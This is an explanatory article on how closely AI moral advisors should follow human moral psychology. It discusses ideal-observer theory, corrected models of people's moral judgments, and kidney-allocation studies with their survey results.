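# How closely an AI moral advisor should follow human moral psychology

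## What a machine moral advisor is, and why it might need to resemble us

A machine moral advisor is an AI system that gives people advice on moral questions and leaves the decision to them. The idea comes from moral philosophy, but much of the debate about it depends on moral psychology, the science of how people form moral judgments and what moves people to act on them. An advisor has to take account of how people actually judge and act. Whether its own judgments should also follow theirs, and how closely, is disputed.

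A shopper who cares about animal welfare may want eggs from hens that really do roam free. At the supermarket she lacks the time and information to check the claims on the boxes, so she goes by the pictures and often buys eggs that fall short of her own standard. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) use this and other cases to propose software that would help people choose according to their own values. The shopper states what she cares about, and the software gathers the facts and recommends the box that best meets her criteria, perhaps with a ranking of the rest. It could also question her to find out what her criteria are, since most people have no worked-out moral theory. A panel of experts would set a few limits so that the software never advises theft or killing. The shopper remains free to ignore the advice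 and buy the cheap eggs.

That freedom separates a moral advisor from an artificial moral agent, a machine that acts on its own moral decisions. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash and must hit either three adults or two children. No person reviews the car's decision before it acts. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines several reasons for building such agents, including the common one that machines would reason better about morality than humans do. People offer the same reason for building advisors, and each debate draws freely on the other. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes advisors from the Socratic assistant, which tries to improve a person's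 own reasoning through dialogue.

Proposals to improve moral decisions with AI date from about 2015, after a longer debate over whether drugs or genetic changes could make people morally better. The proposals were for purpose-built software, but general chatbots arrived instead. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Most of those requests concerned health and careers, according to Newsday, so explicitly moral questions make up a smaller share. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans during 2025 and found that more religious respondents were more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they seek moral advice more widely.

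### The argument for a close but corrected advisor

The case for making an advisor resemble us, though not completely, runs like this:

1. Advice that lies too far from human moral judgment loses its relevance to the people who receive it.
2. Human moral judgment has foibles: influences that the person judging would reject on reflection, such as tiredness, the wording of the question or prejudice.
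3. A system that copied human moral judgment in full, foibles included, would be redundant. It would tell people nothing that they would not have concluded without it.
4. So a moral advisor should stay close to human moral judgment and correct for its foibles.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers, who are often arguing about something else. The philosopher Regina Rini comes closest to making the whole argument in *Raising good robots* (2017). She argues that a machine that teaches itself morality must at some point depart from what seems right to us if it is to escape our limits, as we hoped it would. But people who can still switch the machine off will probably do so once its choices stop making sense to them. Rini is writing about robots that act on their own. The stakes are lower with an advisor because people can simply ignore what it says, but its advice is then wasted.

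The best source for the second premise is Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). They list ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias, and point out that most people agree these should not shape moral judgments. People readily criticize their opponents for them, so calling them errors holds people to a standard they already accept. Giubilini and Savulescu instead distinguish three failures: people handle information badly, they don't stick to their own principles when they judge, and they may not act on their judgments even when they judge well. An advisor can help directly with the first two, but has much less influence over whether people act.

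Liu and colleagues also raise the worry that a moral advisor would be redundant, but for a different reason. To tell good moral advice from bad, a person needs a criterion for good advice, and someone who already has one has little use for the advisor. This worry would apply even to an advisor that copied no one, whereas the third premise is only about copies.

The first premise sets a maximum distance from human judgment, and the second and third set a minimum. The conclusion follows only if advice can correct people's foibles and still be close enough to their judgment for them to use. Kenward and Sinclair doubt that this is possible where it matters most. They argue that machines that encode the current moral consensus help to freeze it, and that people are liable to reject machines with more progressive values. Their main example is the environmental crisis, where they think prevailing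 norms are badly inadequate. But they have in mind a change in the values themselves, whereas the numbered argument requires correcting only what people would disown on reflection, which on many questions will be a small change.

### What a system could match

Fidelity, or how closely a system matches human moral judgment, can concern verdicts, the weights given to considerations, or the process of judging. The premises also leave out this distinction, since they treat distance as a single scale. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a young man torn between fighting in a war for a cause he believed in and staying with a mother who lived only for him. Suppose he would conclude that he should stay. A system matches his verdict if it recommends staying. It matches his weights if it counts his mother's dependence as heavily against the cause as he does. It matches his process if it reaches the verdict the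 way he does, perhaps by picturing her alone and feeling the guilt in advance.

Verdicts are the easiest to check. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000 and which judges a system only by its verdicts. Under this test, a morally competent system would produce judgments that nobody could tell from human ones. But a person and a system can reach the same verdicts while weighing considerations differently. Suppose a person gives a friend's need a weight of 3 and a promise a weight of 2, while a system gives them 3 and 2.9. Both favor helping the friend when only those considerations are in play. If a minor consideration worth 0.5 also supports keeping the promise, the person still favors helping the friend (3 against 2.5), but the system now favors keeping the promise (3.4 against 3). Sinnott-Armstrong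 and Skorburg warn that real considerations do not add up this neatly, because the force of one often depends on the presence of another. This dependence makes hidden disagreement more likely.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue for related reasons that tests of language models rely too much on predicting verdicts and on ready-made scenarios that point out the morally relevant features. They score whether a model finds those features itself, how it weights them, what reasons it attaches to them, whether it reaches a coherent judgment, and whether it identifies missing information. They use the work of ethicists as the standard, so a high score would show good moral reasoning but not necessarily a close match to the ordinary person.

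Process is even harder to assess. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it is hard to tell from the output alone whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues named this the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as giving them "for morally appropriate reasons". Competence in this sense still does not require a human process. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that expert players did not use and some took for a mistake. Rini uses this example to show that a machine can do a task well without doing it our way. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) go further in *Bounded Morality*, arguing that moral alignment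 depends on how much reasoning capacity a system has and how it allocates that capacity, not on directly imitating human judgments.

### Representing human psychology and sharing it

A system represents human moral psychology if it has a model of how people make moral judgments that is accurate enough to predict what they will conclude and what will trouble them. It shares that psychology if it makes moral judgments the same way itself. Among people, for example, a historian of the Inquisition may be able to reconstruct an inquisitor's reasoning step by step without sharing any of it.

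Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that a machine learning system trained on thousands of human judgments can predict new ones, though it "need not endorse or even understand" them. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes full moral judgment as combining thought and motivation, and notes that machine ethics often uses the term in a much weaker sense, for any judgment with moral significance, such as a risk score. A system could represent full moral judgments very well while making only the weaker kind.

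The first premise of the numbered argument requires advice that people can use, and a good model of people may be enough to provide it, even if the advisor does not resemble them. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic version of their advisor for people who want to live as good Catholics but do not know which principles apply in a given case. The design does not require the software to hold Catholic beliefs. Their advisor also has no emotions, yet it could advise that compassion or anger suits the occasion. Rini describes a pianist with a gangrenous hand who says that she would rather die than lose it. A robot surgeon would have to understand why she might prefer that, but would not have to share the preference.

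The other premises also support an advisor that represents human moral psychology, but they give no reason for it to share that psychology. To correct for the effect of a question's wording, a system needs to know how wording sways people without being swayed itself. A system that shared all of human psychology would share its flaws. Anyone who wants an advisor to share human moral psychology needs a further premise, for instance that no system can predict human judgment in unfamiliar cases unless it judges in something like the human way. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

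### Three senses of relevance

The first premise is ambiguous, because advice can be relevant to a person in three senses: she can understand it, it gives reasons that are reasons for her, or it can move her to act. As an example of advice we couldn't understand, Rini imagines machines that protect sofas as carefully as we protect babies, and whose explanation makes no sense to us. Such machines lack an intelligible reason, by which she means one that you can see someone might find morally motivating, whether or not you agree with it.

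An atheist who is told to fast on Friday because the Church requires it understands the advice, but the Church's requirement is not a reason for her to fast. A committed utilitarian may understand the advice to give away half her income, and accept that her own principles require it, but still not give the money.

How closely the advisor must resemble us depends on whether the premise is about understanding or about reasons. If we only need to understand the advice, the advisor can differ from us a great deal. Rini would accept machines making moral decisions that none of us finds acceptable, provided they can give intelligible reasons. If the advice must instead give the person asking a reason to act, it has to stay close to that person's commitments, which may be far from the average. Advice that most people would find absurd can be right for a strict utilitarian. Matching people's verdicts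 isn't enough to make advice relevant in this sense, because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out, a system that invents its own categories might predict those verdicts accurately and still have nothing to offer that anyone would recognise as a reason.

The strictest demand on a moral advisor seems to be that its advice motivate people. Liu and colleagues support this demand by arguing that people may find advice bizarre or unacceptable when it violates their own judgment. But resembling human moral psychology does not cure weakness of will, which can stop people from following advice they fully agree with. Advice can also be useful without moving someone at once. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that it might lead the utilitarian to settle on giving a third of her income, or to decide that utilitarianism asks too much and that she does not believe it after all.

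Another, older reason for closeness does not depend on relevance. On the view Rini calls Organic, and traces from Aristotle to Bernard Williams, morality grows out of human nature, so advice for humans has to start there to be correct. On the Celestial view of Kant and Henry Sidgwick, morality holds for any being that can reason, and human judgment has no special standing if humans have been getting morality wrong. The numbered argument works on both views because it concerns only what advice people can use. Both views also allow for correcting human moral attitudes. Organic philosophers do not defend every inherited attitude, and Rini's example is the habit of valuing men above women, for which nobody has a plausible justification.

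### Bias and noise

The foibles in the second premise cause two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias pushes judgments in the same direction each time. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of people who hold egalitarian principles but whose judgments are distorted by racist intuitions. Noise is variation between judgments of the same case that isn't explained by any relevant difference. For example, a member of a hospital ethics committee might approve a request on Monday that they would have refused on Thursday.

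Bias and noise need different corrections. We can write a judgment as *v* + *b* + *e*, where *v* is what the person would judge without foibles, *b* is a constant bias, and *e* is random noise that averages zero and has a typical size *s*. The average of *n* independent judgments is then *v* + *b*, plus noise of typical size *s*/√*n*. Averaging 25 judgments cuts the noise to a fifth but leaves the bias unchanged. A system that learns to predict someone's average judgment will therefore lose much of her noise without a designed correction, but it will keep all of her bias. For example, Kenward and Sinclair mention programs for screening job applicants that discriminated against women, in conflict with the professed values of the people whose decisions the programs replicated.

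Some foibles can show up as either bias or noise. A wording of a question that always makes people harsher produces a bias, but if the wording varies haphazardly from case to case, the same effect looks like noise.

The phrase "no relevant difference" makes the definition of noise hard to apply. Liu and colleagues hold that much of the variation in moral judgments is useful because it lets people respond to new situations, and that advisors built on one stable set of values would treat it as a defect. Someone who judges a question of policing differently after watching the video of George Floyd's murder may have changed her mind for a good reason. A statistician can measure how much her judgments varied, but whether the video was a relevant difference is a moral question.

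There are three main views of how the advisor should handle these difficulties. The first is that it should predict what people would judge without their errors. For example, it would predict who a surgeon choosing a kidney recipient at 3 a.m. would pick if she were rested and informed. The second is that it should give the advice of an impartial ideal observer, the fully informed and consistent judge whom the philosopher Roderick Firth described. The third is that it should think about morality as people do, a view the philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches by considering three types of machine. The views differ on how to tell an error in moral judgment from a value, whether a faithful copy of human judgment would be useless, and whether people follow moral advice that differs from their own judgment.

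## First view: predict what people would judge without their errors

A kidney transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. The longer he took, the less likely the transplant was to succeed. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

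The surgeon has views about who should get a kidney, and he could probably apply them well with enough time and information. On the first view, a moral advisor should predict the judgment he would make if he were rested, informed and impartial, and tell him what it is. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their version artificial improved democracy. It starts with surveys of what people think, corrects their opinions for common errors, and puts the result into a computer program.

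Hospitals already refer such decisions to ethics committees when there is time. But committee members rarely have time to review all the relevant information, may listen to some colleagues more than to others who make equally good points, and are prone to groupthink. A committee of experts may also hold different values from the public, which pays for public hospitals and has some claim to see its values represented in them.

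The proposal's best feature is that it takes its standard from the people it advises. Suppose two doctors disagree about a patient, and each accuses the other of prejudice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would settle the dispute by predicting what each doctor would judge without ignorance, confusion or bias. If the two predictions agree, an error caused the dispute. If they still differ, the doctors probably have different values, and the program has no reason to overrule either of them. The two philosophers compare this to the way linguists separate what speakers know from what they say, since someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Their model is Firth's ideal observer, but they reach it by correcting the judgments of actual people.

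They reject programming a moral theory into the computer because someone would have to choose the theory, and ethicists disagree about which one is right. W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, is more flexible than most theories, but it doesn't specify which duty takes priority when two conflict. A program that invented its own categories would avoid the choice of theory, but it wouldn't give reasons people recognize, and it would need a huge amount of data because any word in a description might matter. They propose taking the morally relevant categories from people and using machine learning to work out how much each one counts.

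### Building a model of one person's judgment

Researchers begin by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. Answers to the second question provide a list of influences that people themselves regard as biases. The researchers then merge different descriptions of the same feature, and add features from moral theories that participants might have accepted if they had thought of them. Because this editing introduces the researchers' own assumptions, they show the edited list to new participants, who can add or remove features.

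In early surveys by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team, the great majority of participants wanted to ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, wealth, politics and dependence on government aid. Almost all thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and likelihood of success should count. Most also wanted to count smoking and drug or alcohol abuse, even if it occurred before diagnosis. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents.

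People are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should count, so the researchers infer the weights from people's choices. They might ask whether a kidney should go to a patient who would live longer after the transplant or to one who has waited longer and has more children. Participants can also choose to flip a coin. If someone flips a coin when two patients' life expectancies differ by one year, but not when they differ by five, the researchers learn how large a difference has to be before it matters to that person. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so each participant can judge only a selection.

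The researchers then use machine learning to fit a model to each person's choices, and test it on choices not used to fit it. Because the model uses features that people consider relevant, it can often show why someone chose as she did. It can also reveal that she is wrong about her own reasons. For example, if she says that dependents should not count, it would be worth telling her that she favors parents in nearly every pair.

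### An early trial with eight patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2020) tried part of this method in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, using surveys they ran in 2016 and 2017. They studied kidney exchanges, which serve patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. If a husband cannot give his wife a kidney but could give one to a stranger, and the stranger's sister could give one to the wife, the two pairs can trade donors. With many pairs, the possible trades are too complex for people to sort through, so exchanges use algorithms.

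The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four it ought not to. Age led with 80 mentions for considering it and 10 against, though the researchers had used it as an example in the question. Behavior that affects health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. Dependents came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against. The researchers kept only the top three.

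They then gave each feature two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, for a total of 8,092 choices.

To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Every patient *i* has a positive score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a participant chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is

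P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Only the ratios between scores matter, since doubling them all would leave every probability the same. The researchers set the highest score to 1 and estimated the rest from the choices:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
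| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

A 30-year-old who drank heavily scores 0.103 and a 70-year-old who rarely drank scores 0.070, if both are otherwise healthy. The model therefore gives the younger patient a 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, chance of being chosen. By the same calculation, a 30-year-old who rarely drank but has had skin cancer is chosen over an otherwise healthy heavy drinker of the same age about 70% of the time. Participants evidently held heavy drinking against a patient more than past skin cancer.

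The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's, which means only that participants would choose the top patient over the next about 81% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it does not mean that saving the top patient is four times as important. We also can't tell from a probability of 60% whether participants disagreed with each other or were each unsure, because they saw each pair only once and the researchers pooled their answers. Fitting a separate model to each person, as the full method requires, would help to distinguish these two cases.

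The researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of trades that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. The researchers thought it wrong to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because they had not asked survey respondents whether one favored patient should come before two others.

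They compared this algorithm with the standard one by simulating five years of matching 20 times with each. Both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about that rate, whereas the adapted one matched the most favored kind nearly twice as often as the least favored. The algorithms differed mainly on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had about the same chance of being matched under both.

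The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This is encouraging for the method, since a surgeon with one kidney and two patients also needs to know only who comes first. But when two patients have close scores, a small error in the weights can reverse their order, and the surgeon most needs advice in those cases.

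### What simple weights leave out

Eight patients are few enough for each to have a separate score. With more features, separate scores become impractical, so researchers often assume a linear model, in which a patient's score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Each *x* is the value of a feature, such as years on the waiting list, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives it. The patient with the higher score gets the kidney.

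In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) questioned whether people decide like this. Their team again included Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg, who had built such models themselves. They interviewed 20 Americans, asking them to imagine serving on a hospital committee that was designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants discussed which patient features should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study, where many people had changed their answers when they saw those pairs again.

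Many participants said that assigning weights to features best described what they were doing, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Their explanations were often hard to fit into a weighted sum. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise adjusted a feature before counting it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, so a second child added nothing, whereas in a linear model it would add as much as the first. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

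The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought a patient's children mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. In hard cases, some participants discarded small differences and decided by a single feature. One looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the gains were similar. In a linear model, by contrast, several minor features can add up and outweigh the major one.

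Even an accurate weight may not show why people counted a factor. Some participants counted past drinking because it suggested that a patient might not look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the disease. The two groups could give identical answers about the heavy drinkers in Freedman and colleagues' survey but disagree about someone who had been sober for ten years. An advisor given only the weight could not predict either group's answer about that person.

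These interviews don't show that linear models predict badly, because Keswani and colleagues did not fit any models to the answers. The sample was also small, at 20 people, and people's accounts of how they decide may be inaccurate. A weighted sum might still predict most verdicts correctly. It is more likely to fail as an explanation of a verdict or on unfamiliar cases. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and so might rank the priorities differently.

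More flexible models, such as neural networks, might predict better, but they would not offer the recognizable reasons that made the method attractive. Keswani and colleagues suggest models that apply a person's own rules first and use a weighted sum when the rules don't settle the case. They also recommend adding short interviews to the surveys, because four of the 20 participants changed their minds about what mattered as they talked. One first said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, then began to count them as a sign of quality of life. A model fitted to the earlier answers would have predicted a view the participant no longer held, though it is hard to say whether the discussion corrected an error or changed a value.

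### Correcting the model

Even a perfect model of someone's choices would reproduce her mistakes, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to measure the effect of each kind of error and remove it.

To detect ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see how their judgments change. If someone changes her mind when she learns a fact that she considers relevant, her first judgment depended on not knowing it. To detect confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If a participant weighs one feature heavily only when there are nine, the amount of detail may have confused her. To correct for the effects of wording and order, they would work out what people would judge if they had seen both versions of a question.

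Bias is harder to remove. Leaving race out of the descriptions stops it from influencing choices directly, but a postal code can reveal much of the same information. Developers would also have to check whether the program gives kidneys to black and white patients at the same rate when their other features are equal, and correct any gap. They would need data on race to do this, even though the program must not use race to choose between patients.

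The test for confusion could also misclassify a sensible strategy as confusion. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed deliberately ignored features to make a hard choice manageable, so their weights would shift as the number of features grew. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion may be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context, and that they have not tried all of these experiments. Freedman and colleagues did leave out features that participants rejected, such as race, but did not estimate what anyone would have chosen with better information.

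Correcting public opinion for ignorance has a precedent in American law. In 1972, Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that the death penalty was unconstitutional partly because Americans would reject it if they knew the facts. This claim became known as the Marshall hypothesis. Thirty-five states had passed new death penalty laws by 1976, which suggested that the public supported the penalty. Marshall replied in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia* that these laws did not settle the matter, because the relevant opinion was that of an informed public.

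*Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976) tested the hypothesis on 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Interviewers asked for their views and showed them short essays arguing that the death penalty fails to deter crime and is unfair. Marshall cited the results as confirmation, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe them the same way. But *Why Do You Think They Call It CAPITAL Punishment?* (Simon, 2002) finds "at best partial support" for the hypothesis in the results. The evidence about deterrence swayed only people whose support was already weak. The essays on unfairness persuaded readers that the death penalty was less fair than they had thought, but did not reduce their general support for it.

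Later tests have also given qualified support to the claim that an informed public would oppose the death penalty. In *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (1991), only some of the tests supported the claim, and knowledge had little effect on people who favored the death penalty as retribution. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (2022) found that greater knowledge was related to more opposition among 122 people from classes about the death penalty.

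These results count against Marshall's confidence more than against the method. Someone who supports the death penalty because she thinks murderers deserve to die has not made a mistake that statistics on deterrence could correct. If her view stays the same after she reads them, a good prediction of her informed judgment should be that she still supports it. The method needs only a reliable measure of whether and how information changes people's judgments. But the result depends on who selects the information. Vidmar and Sarat's essays made the case against the death penalty, and readers who had also seen the case for it might have responded differently.

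### From one person to a group

A model of one surgeon can advise that surgeon, but a hospital needs a policy that applies to all of its staff. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would combine the individual models into a model of the group, though they say the best way to do this is unclear. Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and estimated one set of scores. They also describe building a model of each person and counting each model's prediction as a vote on each case.

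How the doctors' models are combined can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose two doctors' models each score patient A one point above patient B, and a third doctor's model scores B four points above A. A vote gives the kidney to A, but adding up the points gives it to B. Adding makes sense only if a point means the same thing in every model, and people's choices alone don't guarantee that. Voting avoids this problem but ignores how far apart the scores are. With three patients, pairwise votes may also produce no overall winner. If one model ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

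Keswani and colleagues also point out that a group model cannot represent the group if the individual models it combines misrepresent how people decide. They suggest drawing on citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to agree on a policy. That would let people hear each other's reasons and perhaps change their minds before anyone combines their views.

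An individual surgeon could use a group model differently, to estimate how many of his colleagues, or of the public, would disagree with him about a patient and which features explain the disagreement. This may be useful to know, but their reasons are not necessarily reasons for him. At a public hospital he may be obliged to give the public's values some weight anyway, and the proposal does not specify how much they should count against his own.

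### What the surgeon would do with the advice

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine that the surgeon has a program that has learned from his own choices in hundreds of conflicts. At 3 a.m. he leans toward patient A and checks what the program predicts he would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. If the prediction is also A, he can be more confident. If it is B, he has a reason to stop and think, and to consult the ethics committee if there is time. He may have only minutes, in which case he would have to judge quickly whether he or the program was mistaken.

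Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the program's prediction of what ideal observers would judge as only evidence about what is right, because they think even ideal observers might be wrong in some cases. A survey can show which features people think should count, but not which ones should.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also do not want the program to replace the doctor, at least in the foreseeable future. They think some critics overstate the danger that people who rely on such programs will lose their skill at moral judgment and fail to notice when the program is wrong. But they also hope people will use moral AI as drivers use GPS. Drivers often follow GPS against their own instincts, and someone who follows moral advice that way has largely stopped making their own decisions.

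Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about using AI to allocate kidneys. Thirteen thought it could be useful, but 17 urged caution and significant human oversight. One participant liked the idea of letting a computer do the "cold math" and then following its answer, to avoid feeling guilty about the patient who did not get the kidney.

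## Second view: give the advice of an impartial ideal observer

Suppose a woman finds out that her brother often drives home drunk and wonders whether to report him to the police. She loves him, she is furious with him, and she has no idea what the police would do. On the first view, a moral advisor would start from her own judgments and remove the errors, while on the second it would start from a description of an ideal judge and tell her what that judge would say.

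The best-known description of an ideal observer comes from Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance by disapproving of it. He was trying to explain what moral statements mean, not to design an advisor.

Firth's observer has six traits. It knows every non-ethical fact, including how much the brother drinks and what would happen if his sister reported him. Firth could not limit its knowledge to the morally relevant facts, because he would have had to say what counts as moral, which he was trying to define. It is omnipercipient, so it can picture all these facts vividly at once. It is disinterested, so it does not favor the brother or anyone else. It is dispassionate, so neither love for him nor anger at him affects its reaction. It is consistent, so it reacts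 to the same case in the same way each time. It is otherwise normal, by which Firth meant that it resembles an average human being.

A being could have the first five traits, knowing everything about drunk driving and favoring nobody, and still not care whether anyone dies in a crash. The observer's disapproval therefore has to come from the sixth trait, being normal, which gives it ordinary human psychology. Yet Firth also wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that this takes idealization too far. It is unclear how we could know what such a being would feel about the brother, or why its feelings should move his sister.

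### Turning the observer into software

Giubilini and Savulescu accept that no human could be Firth's observer, but think that software could come closer. Their advisor is dispassionate because it has no emotions. It is consistent because the same criteria, facts and type of request always produce the same advice. It is disinterested unless the user instructs it otherwise, for example by telling it to put her own interests first.

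This software is not omniscient, so it has to select its information. To do that it needs a test of relevance, which Firth left out, and it takes that test from the user's values. All its advice therefore has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer about the brother, whereas this software might tell one sister to report him and another not to.

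The software is not a normal human being either. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a normal human being uses it, so the person and the software together are normal in every respect that she has not delegated. In effect, they give the human part of Firth's observer to the user instead of the judge. She supplies the principles and has to decide whether she can accept the result. They concede that if approving of something is an emotional attitude, as Hume thought, the software cannot approve on her behalf.

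In one of their examples, a man asks the software for a restaurant that is close, cheap and good. The software asks whether anything else matters to him and offers criteria such as animal welfare and fair trade. He chooses animal welfare and explains that he will eat meat if it does not come from intensive farming. The software already has a record that his partner is vegetarian. It checks the restaurants in the area against all these criteria, recommends the best match and ranks the others. It also stores his answers for next time. Without the software, he might have been swayed by a restaurant's name or the color of its sign, both of which affect people's choices even when they are trying to eat ethically.

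The man knows what he values and lacks only facts, so the software can do nearly everything he needs. The sister's case is harder. The software could estimate how likely her brother is to hurt someone and what would happen to him if she reported him. But if she has never decided how to weigh family loyalty against strangers' safety, there is no principle for it to apply. It could ask her about similar cases and infer a rule from her answers, which would bring it close to the first view.

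The advice will sometimes seem wrong to the user, as it might to the utilitarian who is told to give away half her income. Giubilini and Savulescu consider this a strength because it can help people reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their principles fit their judgments about particular cases.

Software that works from the user's principles would help a psychopath as readily as anyone else. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore add limits, which they call moral filters, to rule out advice to steal or kill. They argue that, whether or not there is an objective morality, liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who reject them. The filters would sometimes give the wrong result, since stealing may be right if it saves someone from starvation, but Giubilini and Savulescu think such cases are rare enough to leave to the user's judgment. A more common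 problem is bad advice that breaks no basic rule. A man who believes he owes his elderly parents nothing could get help with neglecting them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that seeing the full consequences of his choices would improve his principles, but he may not care about those consequences.

Lara (2021) makes a different objection in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Once users have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the advice. They need not understand how it follows from those values, so they would probably decide no better without the software than they did before using it.

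### An advisor trained on one person's writing

Many people cannot state their principles, and the principles they do state may change. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model called iSAGE that would infer a person's values from what she has written. The proposal is partly a response to the objection that this kind of advisor assumes fixed values. The user would choose the training texts, which might include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. She could also add records of her behavior, and the model could run on her own device to protect her privacy.

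Their example of a suitable question is whether an environmentalist should fly to see her family. She cares about both her carbon footprint and her relatives, and may not know which matters more to her until she chooses. A model trained on years of her writing might find a pattern she had missed, as a close friend sometimes does.

No one has shown that this would work, and Giubilini and colleagues call its feasibility uncertain. They cite a study in which language models predicted people's preferences from short descriptions with over 80% accuracy, but only for predictions the models reported with high confidence. Such preferences may also be much easier to infer than the weight someone gives to her family.

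The proposal also loses much of what made the observer ideal. The environmentalist's writing includes what she wrote when she was angry, tired or trying to impress people, and training a model on it doesn't make the model disinterested. Her past behavior is ambiguous too. If she has flown home every year, she may value her family more than the climate, or she may give in every year and regret it.

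### How unlike us the ideal judge can be

Correcting more of a person's limitations makes the ideal judge less like her, so its advice may lose its relevance to her. Philosophers have examined this problem most closely in debates about well-being, or what is good for a person.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows all about the first one's body and circumstances. This fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. In general, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

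Railton ties the standard to Lonnie's own desires because he thinks a person's good must be able to engage that person. In *Facts and Values*, also from 1986, he wrote that what is valuable for someone must connect with what he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". Fanciullo reports in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers agree but that there is little consensus on what this requires. It cannot plausibly require that people already want whatever is good for them, since, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, butter pecan ice cream can suit someone who would love it but has never tried it.

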